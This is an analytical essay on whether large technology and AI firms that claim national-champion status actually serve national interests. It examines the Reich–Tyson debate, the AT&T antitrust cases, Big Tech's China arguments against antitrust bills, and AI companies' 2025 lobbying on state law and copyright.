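# Do national champion technology firms behave as national strategic assets?

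## What a national champion is, and how to test whether a firm acts as one

A national champion is a firm that a government favours, or that asks for favour, on the grounds that its success is the nation's success. The term is used in industrial policy, through which governments try to steer what a country makes. It used to describe steelmakers, aircraft builders and computer firms that ministries had founded, merged or protected. More recently, large American technology companies have claimed the role for themselves, usually citing competition with China and often when lawmakers propose to regulate them. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now make the same case. The argument depends on the factual claim that what these firms do with their money, staff and products serves the country they say they represent.

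### Champions and strategic assets

Governments can make a firm a national champion by subsidising it, buying from it in preference to foreign suppliers, pressing its domestic competitors to merge, or blocking a foreign takeover. The background note to the OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009), by David Spector, Antoine Chapsal and Laurent Eymard, describes these methods. Brazil founded Embraer as a state-owned aircraft maker in 1969, supported it with subsidies and preferential purchasing, and privatised it in 1994, when it was on its way to selling aircraft worldwide. In 1968, Britain used research subsidies to induce several domestic computer makers to merge into one firm, International Computers Ltd (ICL).

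Spector and colleagues think the general case for such policies is weak, despite the example of Embraer. They doubt that governments can pick winners, let alone create them, because many mergers fail to make firms more efficient. Protecting an incumbent also hinders productivity growth, much of which comes from better firms taking business from worse ones.

A state that backs a firm does not always do so for the firm's sake. China's government recently moved to invest in DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty*, a commentary in The Wire China, argues that the government wants to coordinate DeepSeek's products with the rest of the country's AI supply chain, and calls it naive to see the investment as simple support for a champion. In the United States, for the most part, no ministry picked the big technology firms as champions. They grew in private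 markets and put themselves forward afterwards.

"Strategic asset" is a separate idea, though people often run the two together. A champion is a firm; a strategic asset is a good, a technology or a capability. Everyday usage is loose. Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2026 that leaders increasingly treat frontier AI models as strategic assets, by which Fried means roughly that security and geopolitics now bear on who may develop and distribute them. The political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, give the term a stricter meaning. An asset is strategic when it needs attention from the highest levels of the state, because firms and individual military services, each acting for itself, will not do what the nation needs against its rivals. They put this as a formula:

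Strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is economic or military usefulness. Freight transport, for example, contributes more to growth than high-end fashion does. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. A company that pays for research into a basic technology captures only part of the gain, so it does less of that research than would be best for the country. Nationalization, in this formula, means how far the externality helps or hurts one country relative to its rivals, not state ownership. Basic medical research scores low on nationalization, however valuable it is, because the results spread everywhere.

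Since the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any one of them is not strategic. Aircraft engines score on all three. The M240 machine gun is essential equipment for an infantry platoon, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so it creates no externality that warrants a head of government's attention. ITER, the 35-nation fusion experiment, is important and very hard to duplicate, but its findings will spread across countries.

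Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which the externality can arise:

- **Cumulative.** Early leaders build up advantages that latecomers struggle to match. Aircraft engines demand so much research spending and accumulated experience that Chinese manufacturers, with state support behind them, still lagged the top producers.
- **Infrastructure.** The asset raises productivity well beyond the firm that supplies it. American railroads did this between 1850 and 1890 by moving workers, enlarging the markets that factories could reach and carrying perishable food.
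- **Dependency.** Someone else can cut off the supply. Germany needed nitrates for explosives in the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, and the British navy stood in between.

The label "strategic" applies to a technology at a particular time (steel has lost it), not to a company. A company can own a strategic technology and run it purely for its shareholders. Ding and Dafoe's theory expects this, so calling a technology strategic is a reason for the state to intervene rather than stay out. On AI, they put most weight on the infrastructure logic. They expected the gains to come over decades, as many industries adopted the technology and with many complementary inventions, and they doubted that private investors could capture most of those gains. If they are right, one developer's lead is only part of what a country stands to gain. A champion behaves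 as a strategic asset if its own choices deliver the wider national benefit that, on this theory, firms tend to neglect.

### Who is "us"? The Reich–Tyson dispute

Americans argued about this in 1990 and 1991, when the rival was Japan. Robert Reich, a public policy scholar and later President Clinton's labor secretary, began the dispute in the *Harvard Business Review* by imagining two companies. Corporation A has American headquarters and owners, but most of its employees are foreign, and it does much of its research and most of its complex manufacturing abroad. Corporation B has foreign headquarters and owners, but does much of its research, design and manufacturing in the United States and has much of its workforce there. Reich thought Corporation B mattered more to America's future. He concluded that government should invest in the skills of people who live in the country and welcome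 any firm that helps them produce more, whoever owns it.

Laura Tyson, an economist whom Clinton later chose to chair the Council of Economic Advisers, replied in The American Prospect in 1991. She thought Reich had asked the right question but got the facts wrong, because hardly any company resembled A or B. In 1988 American multinationals had 78 percent of their assets and 74 percent of their workers in the United States. Their manufacturing operations there paid about 17 percent more per employee than their affiliates in other developed countries. Only 8.6 percent of American companies' research and development (R&D) spending was overseas. The share of the thousand largest American firms with a foreign director had fallen from 17 percent in 1982 to 12 percent in 1990.

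Reich's rejoinder, also in The American Prospect, called these home shares tautological, arguing that a company counts as an American multinational because most of its business is in America. As he put it, that objection fails, because official statistics count any American parent company with foreign affiliates, however its business is divided between home and abroad. He argued more convincingly that the trend could mislead, because many purely domestic firms had cautiously started to expand abroad between 1977 and 1988. Adding them to the sample would raise the average home share even if older multinationals were moving business abroad.

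He wrote that "money is unpatriotic," and his own evidence was about growth overseas. American firms' overseas profits rose 14 percent in 1989, while their domestic profits fell 19 percent. In the first half of 1990, foreign affiliates supplied a record 43 percent of their parents' profits. American companies had raised overseas R&D by 33 percent between 1986 and 1988, against 6 percent at home, as Tyson herself had reported.

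Both sets of figures can be true. A 33 percent rise from a base of about 7 percent moves the overseas share of R&D by less than two percentage points. Tyson was describing where the firms stood, and she said she did not dispute the long-run trend Reich described. By Bob Woodward's account, Clinton told Tyson that she had been right and Reich wrong.

When the magazine returned to Reich and Tyson fourteen years later, both held their positions. Reich thought his prediction had been "understated", and noted that 48 percent of American imports now came from American companies' own operations abroad. Tyson answered that in 2001 American multinationals still did 77 percent of their production, 79 percent of their capital spending and 74 percent of their hiring at home.

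Newer figures give each side some support. *Activities of U.S. Multinational Enterprises in 2023* (US Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2025) attributes 76 percent of American multinationals' value added and 80 percent of their capital spending to their home operations. Those shares have barely changed since 2001, as Tyson would have expected. The home share of jobs has fallen to 68 percent, but Tyson's 1988 figure is a poor baseline for measuring the drop. Her first article puts the 1977 share below 74 percent and her second puts it at nearly 78, presumably because the underlying series count affiliates differently. Foreign affiliates now do 15 percent of the firms' R&D, up from 8.8 percent in 1982, although Tyson thought R&D was the activity most firmly rooted at home. Firms like Corporation B still account for a small share of American jobs. Foreign-owned affiliates had 4.1 percent of nonbank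 employment in 1988, and the bureau's *Activities of U.S. Affiliates of Foreign Multinational Enterprises, 2024* puts majority-owned affiliates at 6.1 percent of private employment.

These figures are averages across all industries, including retailers, drug makers and hauliers, so we can infer little from them about any one technology firm. They also leave out much of what Reich cared about, because they are based on ownership. He pointed out that most of the foreign value in American products arrives through supply contracts, licences and joint ventures. If a company designs chips in California and pays an unrelated firm in Taiwan to make them, the affiliate figures exclude that production.

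Tyson and Reich disagreed less about national security than about other issues. Tyson thought foreign firms would never be fully interchangeable with American ones for defence purposes. But she also wrote that control of production sometimes matters more than ownership, and she wanted stricter antitrust supervision of defence suppliers, including American ones. Reich agreed with nearly all of this and asked only why American firms should ever face looser requirements than foreign ones.

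Reich offered Europe as a model, since its semiconductor research consortium had just admitted IBM. The consortium was also reconsidering the membership of ICL, which the British government had built as a national champion in 1968, because Fujitsu, a foreign rival, had bought it. Reich attributed this to fear of a Japanese cartel, but the case could equally support Tyson's view that the owner's nationality matters.

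### The link premise

Tyson began her article with "Engine" Charlie Wilson, the chief executive of General Motors after the Second World War, as the emblem of a belief most Americans took for granted, that what is good for companies like GM is good for the nation. The technology firms' argument depends on a more specific version of this belief, which can be called the link premise. It holds that a firm's lead is its home country's lead, so whatever slows the firm weakens the country.

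The link premise is that a firm's gains go to its country, and that slowing the firm therefore deprives the country of something that matters. Evidence about what firms do bears mainly on the first part. Even if all of a firm's gains went to its country, the firm might lose a sale or spend a month on extra testing without harming the nation. A firm's conduct can therefore weaken the premise more easily than it can prove it.

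The usual argument for the first half is financial. *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that companies pay for research and new factories out of global sales, so cutting them off from large markets shrinks the capital behind American innovation. The article still supports targeted restrictions on the most sensitive technologies. The argument is serious, but it has an awkward result: a large foreign business, which might look like divided loyalty, becomes evidence of national service.

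### Law, government and national interest

"Acting in the national interest" can mean at least three things. A firm may obey the law. It may follow the wishes of the government of the day, even when no law requires it to. Or it may serve the country's longer-run interest, whatever the law currently requires or the government wants. People debating national champions switch between these meanings, but a firm can easily do one without the others.

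Avtex, an American company, announced in November 1988 that it would close because of foreign competition, and no law prevented it from doing so. It was the only producer of the rayon fibres used in American missiles and rockets, and certifying a substitute would have taken longer than the existing stock would last. Ding and Dafoe cite this as an example of a dependency that military planners had overlooked. Officials and the aerospace industry eventually negotiated a deal to keep the plant open.

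Governments misjudge the national interest too. In 1986 the United States designated the whole machine tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. According to Ding and Dafoe, the limits held back suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were beginning to reduce American dependence on Japan for some types of tool. An American importer that cooperated fully would have helped preserve the dependence that the policy was meant to reduce.

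Governments also change, and what makes a firm useful to one administration may be the opposite of what the next wants. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accepted a government-supervised rollout of its GPT-5.6 model, which Fried cites as a sign of growing state authority over AI. Accepting supervision is plainly the second kind of conduct, but whether it is also the third depends on how well the supervisors judged.

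On who should decide what the longer-run interest is, Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* argues that companies may lead innovation but governments should make decisions about defence and national security, since companies do not answer to voters. But a firm that refuses its government on principle can give the same reasons in public as one that refuses because the work pays badly, so it helps to look at what each gave up.

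### Four tests

The public record is detailed enough to examine four areas of a firm's conduct: where its revenue comes from, what it does offshore, how it deals with its government, and how it complies with export controls. Export controls are laws that forbid, or require a license for, the sale of listed technology to particular countries, firms or uses.

| Test | Conduct that would support the link premise | Conduct that would count against it |
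|---|---|---|
| Foreign revenue | The firm spends foreign earnings on research at home and gives up sales abroad when home security requires it | The firm lobbies to keep a rival country's market open, or makes concessions to a foreign government to stay there |
| Offshore operations | The firm keeps its research, advanced design and most important computing at home or in allied countries | The firm builds up a rival's capabilities, or moves work and assets abroad to escape home rules |
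| Government cooperation | The firm accepts costs or lost business to meet its government's security needs | The firm cooperates only where it pays, and serves a rival state on similar terms |
| Export compliance | The firm checks its buyers, refuses doubtful orders and reports suspected evasion | The firm breaks the rules, avoids learning where its goods end up, or redesigns products to slip under a limit |

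A firm's share of revenue from abroad is little help in judging whether it acts as a national champion unless we also know what the firm does when a sale conflicts with a national security interest. Ding and Dafoe use the machines that make computer chips to show why such conflicts arise. American firms held about half the world market for these machines, which gave Washington leverage over China. But the leader in this industry stays ahead by selling as much as possible everywhere, so a ban on sales to China could shift business, and in time the lead, to European and Japanese competitors. A firm that argues against such a ban may be right about the national interest, but it would make the same argument if it were wrong.

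Offshore work should be sorted by type and by country. A research laboratory in Britain, a tax structure in Ireland and an engineering team in China are all offshore, but only the engineering team has much to do with a rival's strength. The leading countries also differ by measure in BEA's 2023 figures. Ireland, where American companies book a good deal of income for tax reasons, is among the top three for value added by American-controlled affiliates but not among the top five for employment. China is in the top five for employment but not in the top three for R&D.

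Cooperation with government is the easiest of the four to overrate. Selling cloud computing to a defence ministry is weak evidence that a firm acts as a national champion, because a foreign supplier would gladly make the same sale. Stronger evidence would be cooperation against the firm's commercial interest, such as turning away a profitable customer at the government's request when no law requires it. A refusal does not necessarily count against a firm, since the request might be unlawful or unwise.

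Violating export controls is strong evidence that a firm does not act as a national champion, but complying with them is only weak evidence that it does, because the law requires everyone to comply. American controls apply to many foreign companies that use American technology, and nobody calls those companies American champions for complying. What a firm does beyond the legal minimum is better evidence. One example is whether it tries to prevent diversion, where controlled goods reach a forbidden user through intermediaries, usually in a third country. A manufacturer can often stay within the law without looking very hard at where its products go.

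The public record is biased in both directions. Press reports make almost any exporter look worse than it is, because a smuggling indictment makes news and a refused order does not. The total number of shipments is often missing, so readers can't tell whether ten violations occurred among a hundred shipments or a million. Some of the closest cooperation between technology firms and intelligence or defence agencies is classified, so a firm that appears to do nothing for its government may be doing a great deal. Other biases favour the firms. Successful evasion leaves no indictment, and companies advertise their patriotism when a bill they dislike is before a legislature.

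## How the champion argument was used against antitrust law

"Engine" Charlie Wilson, the General Motors chief executive whom Tyson used as a symbol of faith in big companies, became President Eisenhower's defense secretary in 1953. That year he tried to help the telephone company AT&T out of an antitrust case. Antitrust law forbids a firm to monopolise a market by shutting out competitors, and a court can break up a company that does so. The Justice Department had sued AT&T in 1949 and wanted it to sell Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. In a hand-delivered letter written by AT&T, Wilson asked the attorney general to settle without the sale, which he said would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation."

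### What the Defense Department asked for AT&T

Judge Harold Greene of the US District Court for the District of Columbia described AT&T's lobbying against an earlier antitrust case in his 1982 opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, drawing on a House investigation. In February 1952, before Eisenhower took office, the president of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, asked the defense secretary to help get the case suspended until the Korean War ended, but the attorney general refused. Eisenhower's officials were more receptive. AT&T's general counsel recorded the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, as saying that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case." In 1956 the government and AT&T agreed to a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of businesses other than regulated communications and license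 its patents to anyone who applied.

The Defense Department did depend on AT&T. According to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* (the title should say Western Electric), the company was building missiles and managing Sandia National Laboratories, and was about to receive a major contract for SAGE, an air-defence computer network. Even so, the Federal Judicial Center reports that House hearings on how the settlement came about damaged the reputation of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

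In November 1974 the Department of Justice sued AT&T again, seeking "substantial divestiture." Caspar Weinberger became defense secretary in January 1981, as the trial was starting, and wanted the suit dropped. George Bolling, an army colonel who had worked in military telecommunications, describes the dispute in *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (1983). Weinberger wrote to the attorney general that command and control of strategic weapons depended on AT&T's network, the only one in the country that could do the job. In April his deputy, Frank Carlucci, told William Baxter, the Justice Department official in charge of the case, that it should be dismissed. Baxter told the press he intended "to litigate it to the eyeballs." In June the Defense Department sent Justice a study predicting that a breakup would have a "lethal long-term effect," because effective planning of the whole network would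 eventually stop.

AT&T offered the study as evidence, and Greene held a hearing on its origins. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981) he found that the Defense Communications Agency had taken the technical portions almost entirely from AT&T, and that nobody at the agency seemed able to check them. AT&T employees had offered ideas in at least three meetings. The agency had not consulted any telecommunications company that favoured a breakup. It sent 43 copies of the study to government offices and one to AT&T's Bell System, about a week before the Justice Department got its own.

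Greene blamed the agency's staff, not AT&T. He admitted the study because the department had held this view since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without the company's help, but he gave it less weight than independent work. That is a reasonable way to treat security testimony that favours a firm, because a witness's ties to the firm limit what the testimony can prove on its own but do not make it false.

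AT&T settled in January 1982, giving up its 22 local telephone companies but keeping Western Electric, Bell Laboratories and the long-distance network. The settlement also lifted the 1956 restrictions, which allowed AT&T to enter the computer business. History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement* attributes the decision to fear that Congress would pass something worse. Weinberger did not get the dismissal he had asked for, but the Defense Department did get a clause requiring the local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The breakup took effect on 1 January 1984, leaving a smaller AT&T and seven regional companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The American Telephone and Telegraph Divestiture* describes the regional companies' structure.

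Bolling feared that without one company in charge from end to end, military communications would respond more slowly in a crisis. He also expected the competitive market to offer the military many opportunities. He finished the book before the breakup took effect, so it shows what an informed officer feared in 1983, not what happened afterwards.

### The China argument, 2018–2020

AT&T's defenders were talking about a network that the military used every day. Technology firms talk mostly about commercial rivalry, arguing that if Washington weakens an American company, a Chinese one will take its place.

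*Digital Competition with China Starts with Competition at Home* (Wheeler, 2020), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, collects remarks by technology executives warning against breaking up or regulating their companies. When Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate in April 2018, an Associated Press photographer captured his notes. On breaking up Facebook, they read "US tech companies key asset for America, break up strengthens Chinese companies." Zuckerberg also told an interviewer that if the country decided to "clip the wings" of its companies, others that "don't share the values that we have" would take over their work. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said on CNBC in 2019 that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told CNN that regulating "for the sake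 of regulating" could have consequences for national security.

Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, also spoke against restructuring the industry in 2019. But in the remark that Wheeler quotes, he argued, without reference to China, that the platforms cost consumers nothing and had brought them innumerable benefits.

Other companies also invoked the rivalry with China. T-Mobile and Sprint presented their merger as a way to keep up with China in 5G wireless, and the executive running Libra, Facebook's planned digital currency, warned that blocking it would leave the market to a Chinese one. Wheeler discloses that he had rejected a similar merger as chairman, which gives him a stake in the first example.

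In July 2020 a House antitrust subcommittee questioned four chief executives: Zuckerberg, Pichai, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Tim Cook of Apple. Gil Barndollar of the think tank Defense Priorities noted in Newsweek that only Zuckerberg named China in his opening statement. The China argument at that hearing therefore came mainly from Facebook, which was shut out of mainland China but sold a great deal of advertising to TikTok, the Chinese-owned video service. Bezos argued for the value of large companies and cited Boeing. Barndollar thought Boeing was an unfortunate example because its engineering culture had decayed as it became America's jet monopoly.

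### What a breakup might cost

Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, made a more careful case in the Wall Street Journal. *The Antitrust Threat to National Security* (2019) described two services that depend on the firms' size, military cloud computing and intelligence. The Pentagon had found only two eligible bidders, Amazon and Microsoft, for JEDI, its planned global military cloud. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act compels American companies to hand over data on suspected foreign agents, and large platforms attract such people from all over the world. Bateman expected that smaller successors would lose users to Chinese services, which can ignore the act, and that each would see only part of a suspect's online activity.

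Later events weakened the JEDI example somewhat. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 and the next year divided its replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. That is twice as many suppliers, though all four are very large. The surveillance argument has held up better, but it is little evidence of the firms' loyalty, because the law compels them to hand over the data.

Bateman thought the firms had also harmed American interests, for instance through Google's research centre in China, and had used their influence to avoid answering for it. He wanted courts to fit any remedy for illegal conduct to security needs, and Congress to hear from security experts before anyone broke up a company, rather than have Washington leave the firms alone. The effect of a breakup on security depends heavily on which part of the company a court separates. Separating Instagram from Facebook,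 for example, would not affect any military data centre.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, bases its argument on research spending. ITIF's *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security*, published in January 2025, estimates that the five largest American technology companies spend over $150 billion a year on research and development, more than any country except the United States and China. A large firm can spread research costs over more sales, so it can afford long, risky projects that would bankrupt a small one. ITIF cites Google's work on quantum computing and the cost of developing a model like GPT-4, which exceeds $100 million for computing alone. In *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China*, written the year before, ITIF calculated that the five firms had outspent the top 81 Chinese-owned companies combined in 2021. It added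 that American deficits rule out subsidies on China's scale, so the companies must pay for the competition themselves.

These figures are good evidence that a handful of firms carries out much of American research. But they don't establish how much of that research would stop after a breakup, since the successor companies would together inherit the engineers and the revenue. GPT-4 is also an awkward example because it came from OpenAI, which was not one of the five, although it relied on Microsoft's money and computers. The case suggests that frontier research needs a lot of capital, but not that the incumbents need protection.

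ITIF tries to fill the gap with historical examples. It says Japanese companies benefited when the Justice Department made RCA, then the world's largest consumer electronics firm, give away its patents. It also says that AT&T's transistor licences helped Siemens and Ericsson, that the 1984 breakup of AT&T led to the decline of Bell Laboratories, and that IBM, facing its own antitrust suit, became timid and lost its lead.

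Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who later advised President Biden on competition policy, drew the opposite conclusion from the same decades in a 2018 New York Times article. He argued that Japan backed its champions against America, while the United States prosecuted IBM and AT&T and got new industries in software, personal computers and the internet. Both accounts rely heavily on the order of events as evidence of cause. The IBM example is especially weak for either side because the Justice Department dropped that case, without a breakup, on the day AT&T settled.

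Better evidence comes from research on the 1956 decree that Wilson's letter helped to bring about, which required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares the number of later inventions that built on those patents with the number that built on closely matched patents from other owners. Innovation rose and stayed higher, but only outside telecommunications. A 2017 working-paper version put the overall increase at 17 percent and attributed it mainly to young and small companies.

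The result counts against ITIF's claim that antitrust action did more harm than good. It does not answer the complaint about Siemens and Ericsson, because a rise in invention can benefit foreign firms as well as American ones. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, the study addresses the externality but does not settle nationalization. A plausible reason for the lack of gains in telecommunications is that the decree left Western Electric as the Bell System's supplier, so a newcomer with a better telephone switch had few potential customers. If so, the remedy that the Defense Department had argued against, separating Western Electric from the Bell System, might have helped the industry.

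Critics also doubt that dominant firms do the research a country needs. Ellis and Frederick (2022), in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that a monopolist gains less from an invention that replaces its own sales. They give the example of a telephone answering machine built by a Bell engineer in the 1930s, which AT&T's managers suppressed for more than twenty years because they feared people would make fewer calls. Ellis and Frederick would rather rely on newer defence companies such as Anduril and Shield AI. ITIF answers that many small firms are "sitting ducks" for Chinese rivals backed by state money.

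Wheeler argues that China has more people and therefore more data, so America has to win by out-inventing it. He thinks the large platforms prevent this by hoarding the data that other innovators need, and he would open that data to competitors without necessarily breaking up the companies. The proposal is coherent, but he offers little measurement of how much invention the hoarding prevents. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argued in 2020 that the firms' business ties with China are themselves a security problem because they give Beijing leverage. Of these replies, Sitaraman's bears most directly on the link premise, and its strength depends on what each firm has done in China.

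### The bills of 2021 and 2022

The House Judiciary Committee approved six antitrust bills in June 2021. One would have let the government force the largest platforms to sell off businesses, but the two bills that got furthest in the Senate were milder. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped dominant platforms from favouring their own products. The Open App Markets Act would have opened Apple's and Google's phones to competing app stores. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved both in early 2022 with bipartisan support. Neither would have broken up a company, so the costs that Bateman and ITIF describe had little bearing on them.

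The security campaign continued anyway in September 2021, when twelve former national security officials signed a letter warning against the antitrust bills. All twelve had ties to the large technology companies, according to a Politico report cited by Ellis and Frederick. Ellis and Frederick add that dozens of former officials made similar arguments in letters, articles and speeches. Serving defense secretaries had pleaded for AT&T in 1953 and 1981, but this time the serving administration supported the first of the two Senate bills.

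The campaign's most specific claim was that the bills would force platforms to lower their defences, exposing Americans' data to hostile states. Ellis and Frederick dispute this by citing the text of the first Senate bill, which gave no protection to companies controlled by a foreign adversary and did not require anyone to share data with an entity that the government had sanctioned or judged a security risk. A platform could still tighten security if it treated its own products and everyone else's alike. Apple said that letting users install apps from outside its store would open iPhones to attack, but it already allows this on Macs, which it advertises as secure.

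Ellis and Frederick have the stronger argument about the wording of the bills. They concede that courts and regulators would have had to refine the exceptions. A company unsure what the exceptions allowed might have hesitated to block a suspicious app for fear of a lawsuit, but that risk is much smaller than the one the former officials described.

Neither Senate bill reached a floor vote, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. Their sponsors have since reintroduced versions of them. Two lesser measures from the House package became law together in December 2022. One raised the fees for reviewing large mergers, and the other let state attorneys general keep their antitrust cases in the courts they choose. The same law requires merging companies to disclose subsidies from foreign adversaries such as China, so in this respect concern about China made antitrust law stricter.

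It is hard to say how much the security argument contributed to the failure of the main bills. Some Democratic senators worried that the first bill would hinder content moderation, a concern unrelated to Chinese competition. The companies lobbied on many grounds, and the Senate's leaders had little floor time left before the midterm elections.

### The American Edge Project

Much of the public campaign came from the American Edge Project, incorporated in late 2019. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of the large platforms, examined American Edge's first tax filing in *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust*. Up to October 2020, American Edge had received a single donation, of $4 million. Facebook had said in May 2020 that it was contributing, so the watchdog inferred that Facebook was the only funder.

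Later records support most of that inference. *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, a 2024 report in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that Meta, formerly Facebook, gave the group $38 million over the first two fiscal years, based on tax records and CNBC's reporting. The group received another $47.5 million in fiscal 2021–22 from a source it did not have to name.

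American Edge presented itself as a coalition of 24 member organisations, with former officials from both parties as advisers. According to the Tech Transparency Project, it gave eight of those members grants of $7,500 to $25,000 in 2020, and at least four others received money directly from Facebook. The largest grant went to the Lexington Institute, a conservative think tank. The institute published a paper arguing that the United States would lose its place as the leading power if its technology sector faltered, and disclosed the funding on the last page.

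The watchdog traced over $5.4 million in advertising up to December 2021, including nearly $3 million for television and $935,000 for sponsoring newsletters that congressional staff read. The first advertisement, in August 2020, only praised technology for keeping people connected during the pandemic. In June 2021, a blog post listed five ways the House bills would let China win. By August 2021, the advertising showed the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia with the message that "overreaching bills will strengthen our adversaries." In its own advertisements that year, Facebook welcomed new internet regulation on privacy and elections and did not mention antitrust.

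American Edge also commissioned five opinion polls from the research company Ipsos. In one, 81 percent of voters thought it dangerous for the country to fall behind others in technology. American Edge's advisers quoted the figure in articles against the bills, but it is evidence of widespread worry, not of opposition to any bill. When Vox and the polling group Data for Progress asked more directly in 2021, 59 percent of respondents supported breaking up the big technology companies.

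In 2024 the group turned to AI. According to Transformer's analysis of Meta's advertising records, it spent $150,000 to $190,000 between February and June on more than 150 Facebook advertisements against AI regulation, which 6 to 7.5 million people saw. That is a small sum compared with the antitrust campaign. The advertisements warned that regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States, and one called regulation "pro-China legislation." None specified which bill the group opposed, so readers could not check whether a particular rule would slow an American developer.

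Doug Kelly, the group's chief executive, told Transformer that China has a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader, and that it matters greatly which country builds the future. The group's template letter to members of Congress relied on a narrower fact, China's widening lead in AI patent filings. China had built that lead while the United States had no general federal law regulating AI.

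## How the argument moved to AI regulation

The American Edge Project's AI advertisements of 2024 repeated a case that companies were already making to Congress in person. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. At the first, in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told a different Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", the Washington Post reported. By then OpenAI was asking Washington for protection from state regulators, arguing that China would otherwise benefit.

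### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony. Three dealt with general rules and legislation, and the others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, such as the technology industry, academia or government, then grouped passages of testimony into themes. Three ideas recurred among industry witnesses and senators: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and what Leach calls "AI nationalism."

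Leach uses that term for the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Some of the statements under this heading treat light regulation as the American way. Rijul Gupta, who ran DeepMedia, warned senators against "the Chinese model approach," which he contrasted with America's market-driven tradition. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Other statements describe a contest between countries. Senator Chris Coons, for example, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party. Leach also includes Senator Richard Blumenthal's remark that AI is a form of expression.

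The category is broad and includes remarks that have little to do with foreign rivals. One is Altman's plea that new laws should spare small companies and researchers, although the passage Leach quotes does not mention another country. Along with the warning about China, Gupta said that "something needs to be done." Leach gives examples of each theme but no counts, so the study shows that witnesses made the argument and some senators repeated it, but not how much of the testimony relied on it. Leach also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so the ten from industry were either just under half of the total or well over half.

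Leach quotes William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, telling senators to balance national security and the misuse of technology "against preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area." This is evidence against the link premise, because Dally treated the U.S. lead and national security as separate goals that can conflict.

Leach finds a contradiction in the industry's position, since witnesses called AI unstoppable and also so fragile that anything beyond light rules would stall it. The companies could fairly reply that AI in general could be unstoppable while America's lead in it is easy to lose. But they would need evidence that a particular rule would make the country lose its lead, and Leach finds that the testimony relied mostly on speculation about the future.

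### What the companies asked for in March 2025

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download. The White House then invited comments on an "AI Action Plan" to keep the United States dominant. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) cited R1 in their submissions.

The main requests for lighter rules concerned state law and copyright. OpenAI (2025) counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. It argued that such laws help China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI proposed that developers who volunteered to work with a federal office on testing and standards should get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. Its example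 of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed six months earlier.

OpenAI also wanted the government to treat training on copyrighted works as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses of protected material without permission. If Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over."

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) contains similar requests on both subjects. Google added that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models. IBM and the lobbying group TechNet also wanted the federal government to override state laws, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). TechNet asked for a moratorium on state laws on frontier model development until national standards existed.

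Meta devoted most of its submission to open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta's claim that export controls on these models "would take the U.S. out of that race" and leave companies like DeepSeek to set the world's standard. Meta also wanted Trump to declare AI training fair use by executive order. Platformer objected that OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for these policies before DeepSeek was widely known. It added that researchers had been caught using Meta's Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

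A company can find new evidence for an old view, so the first objection proves little. The bigger weakness is that no state had a frontier-model law in force when DeepSeek narrowed the gap. DeepSeek's progress could show that the American lead was small, as OpenAI argued, but not that state regulation had reduced it.

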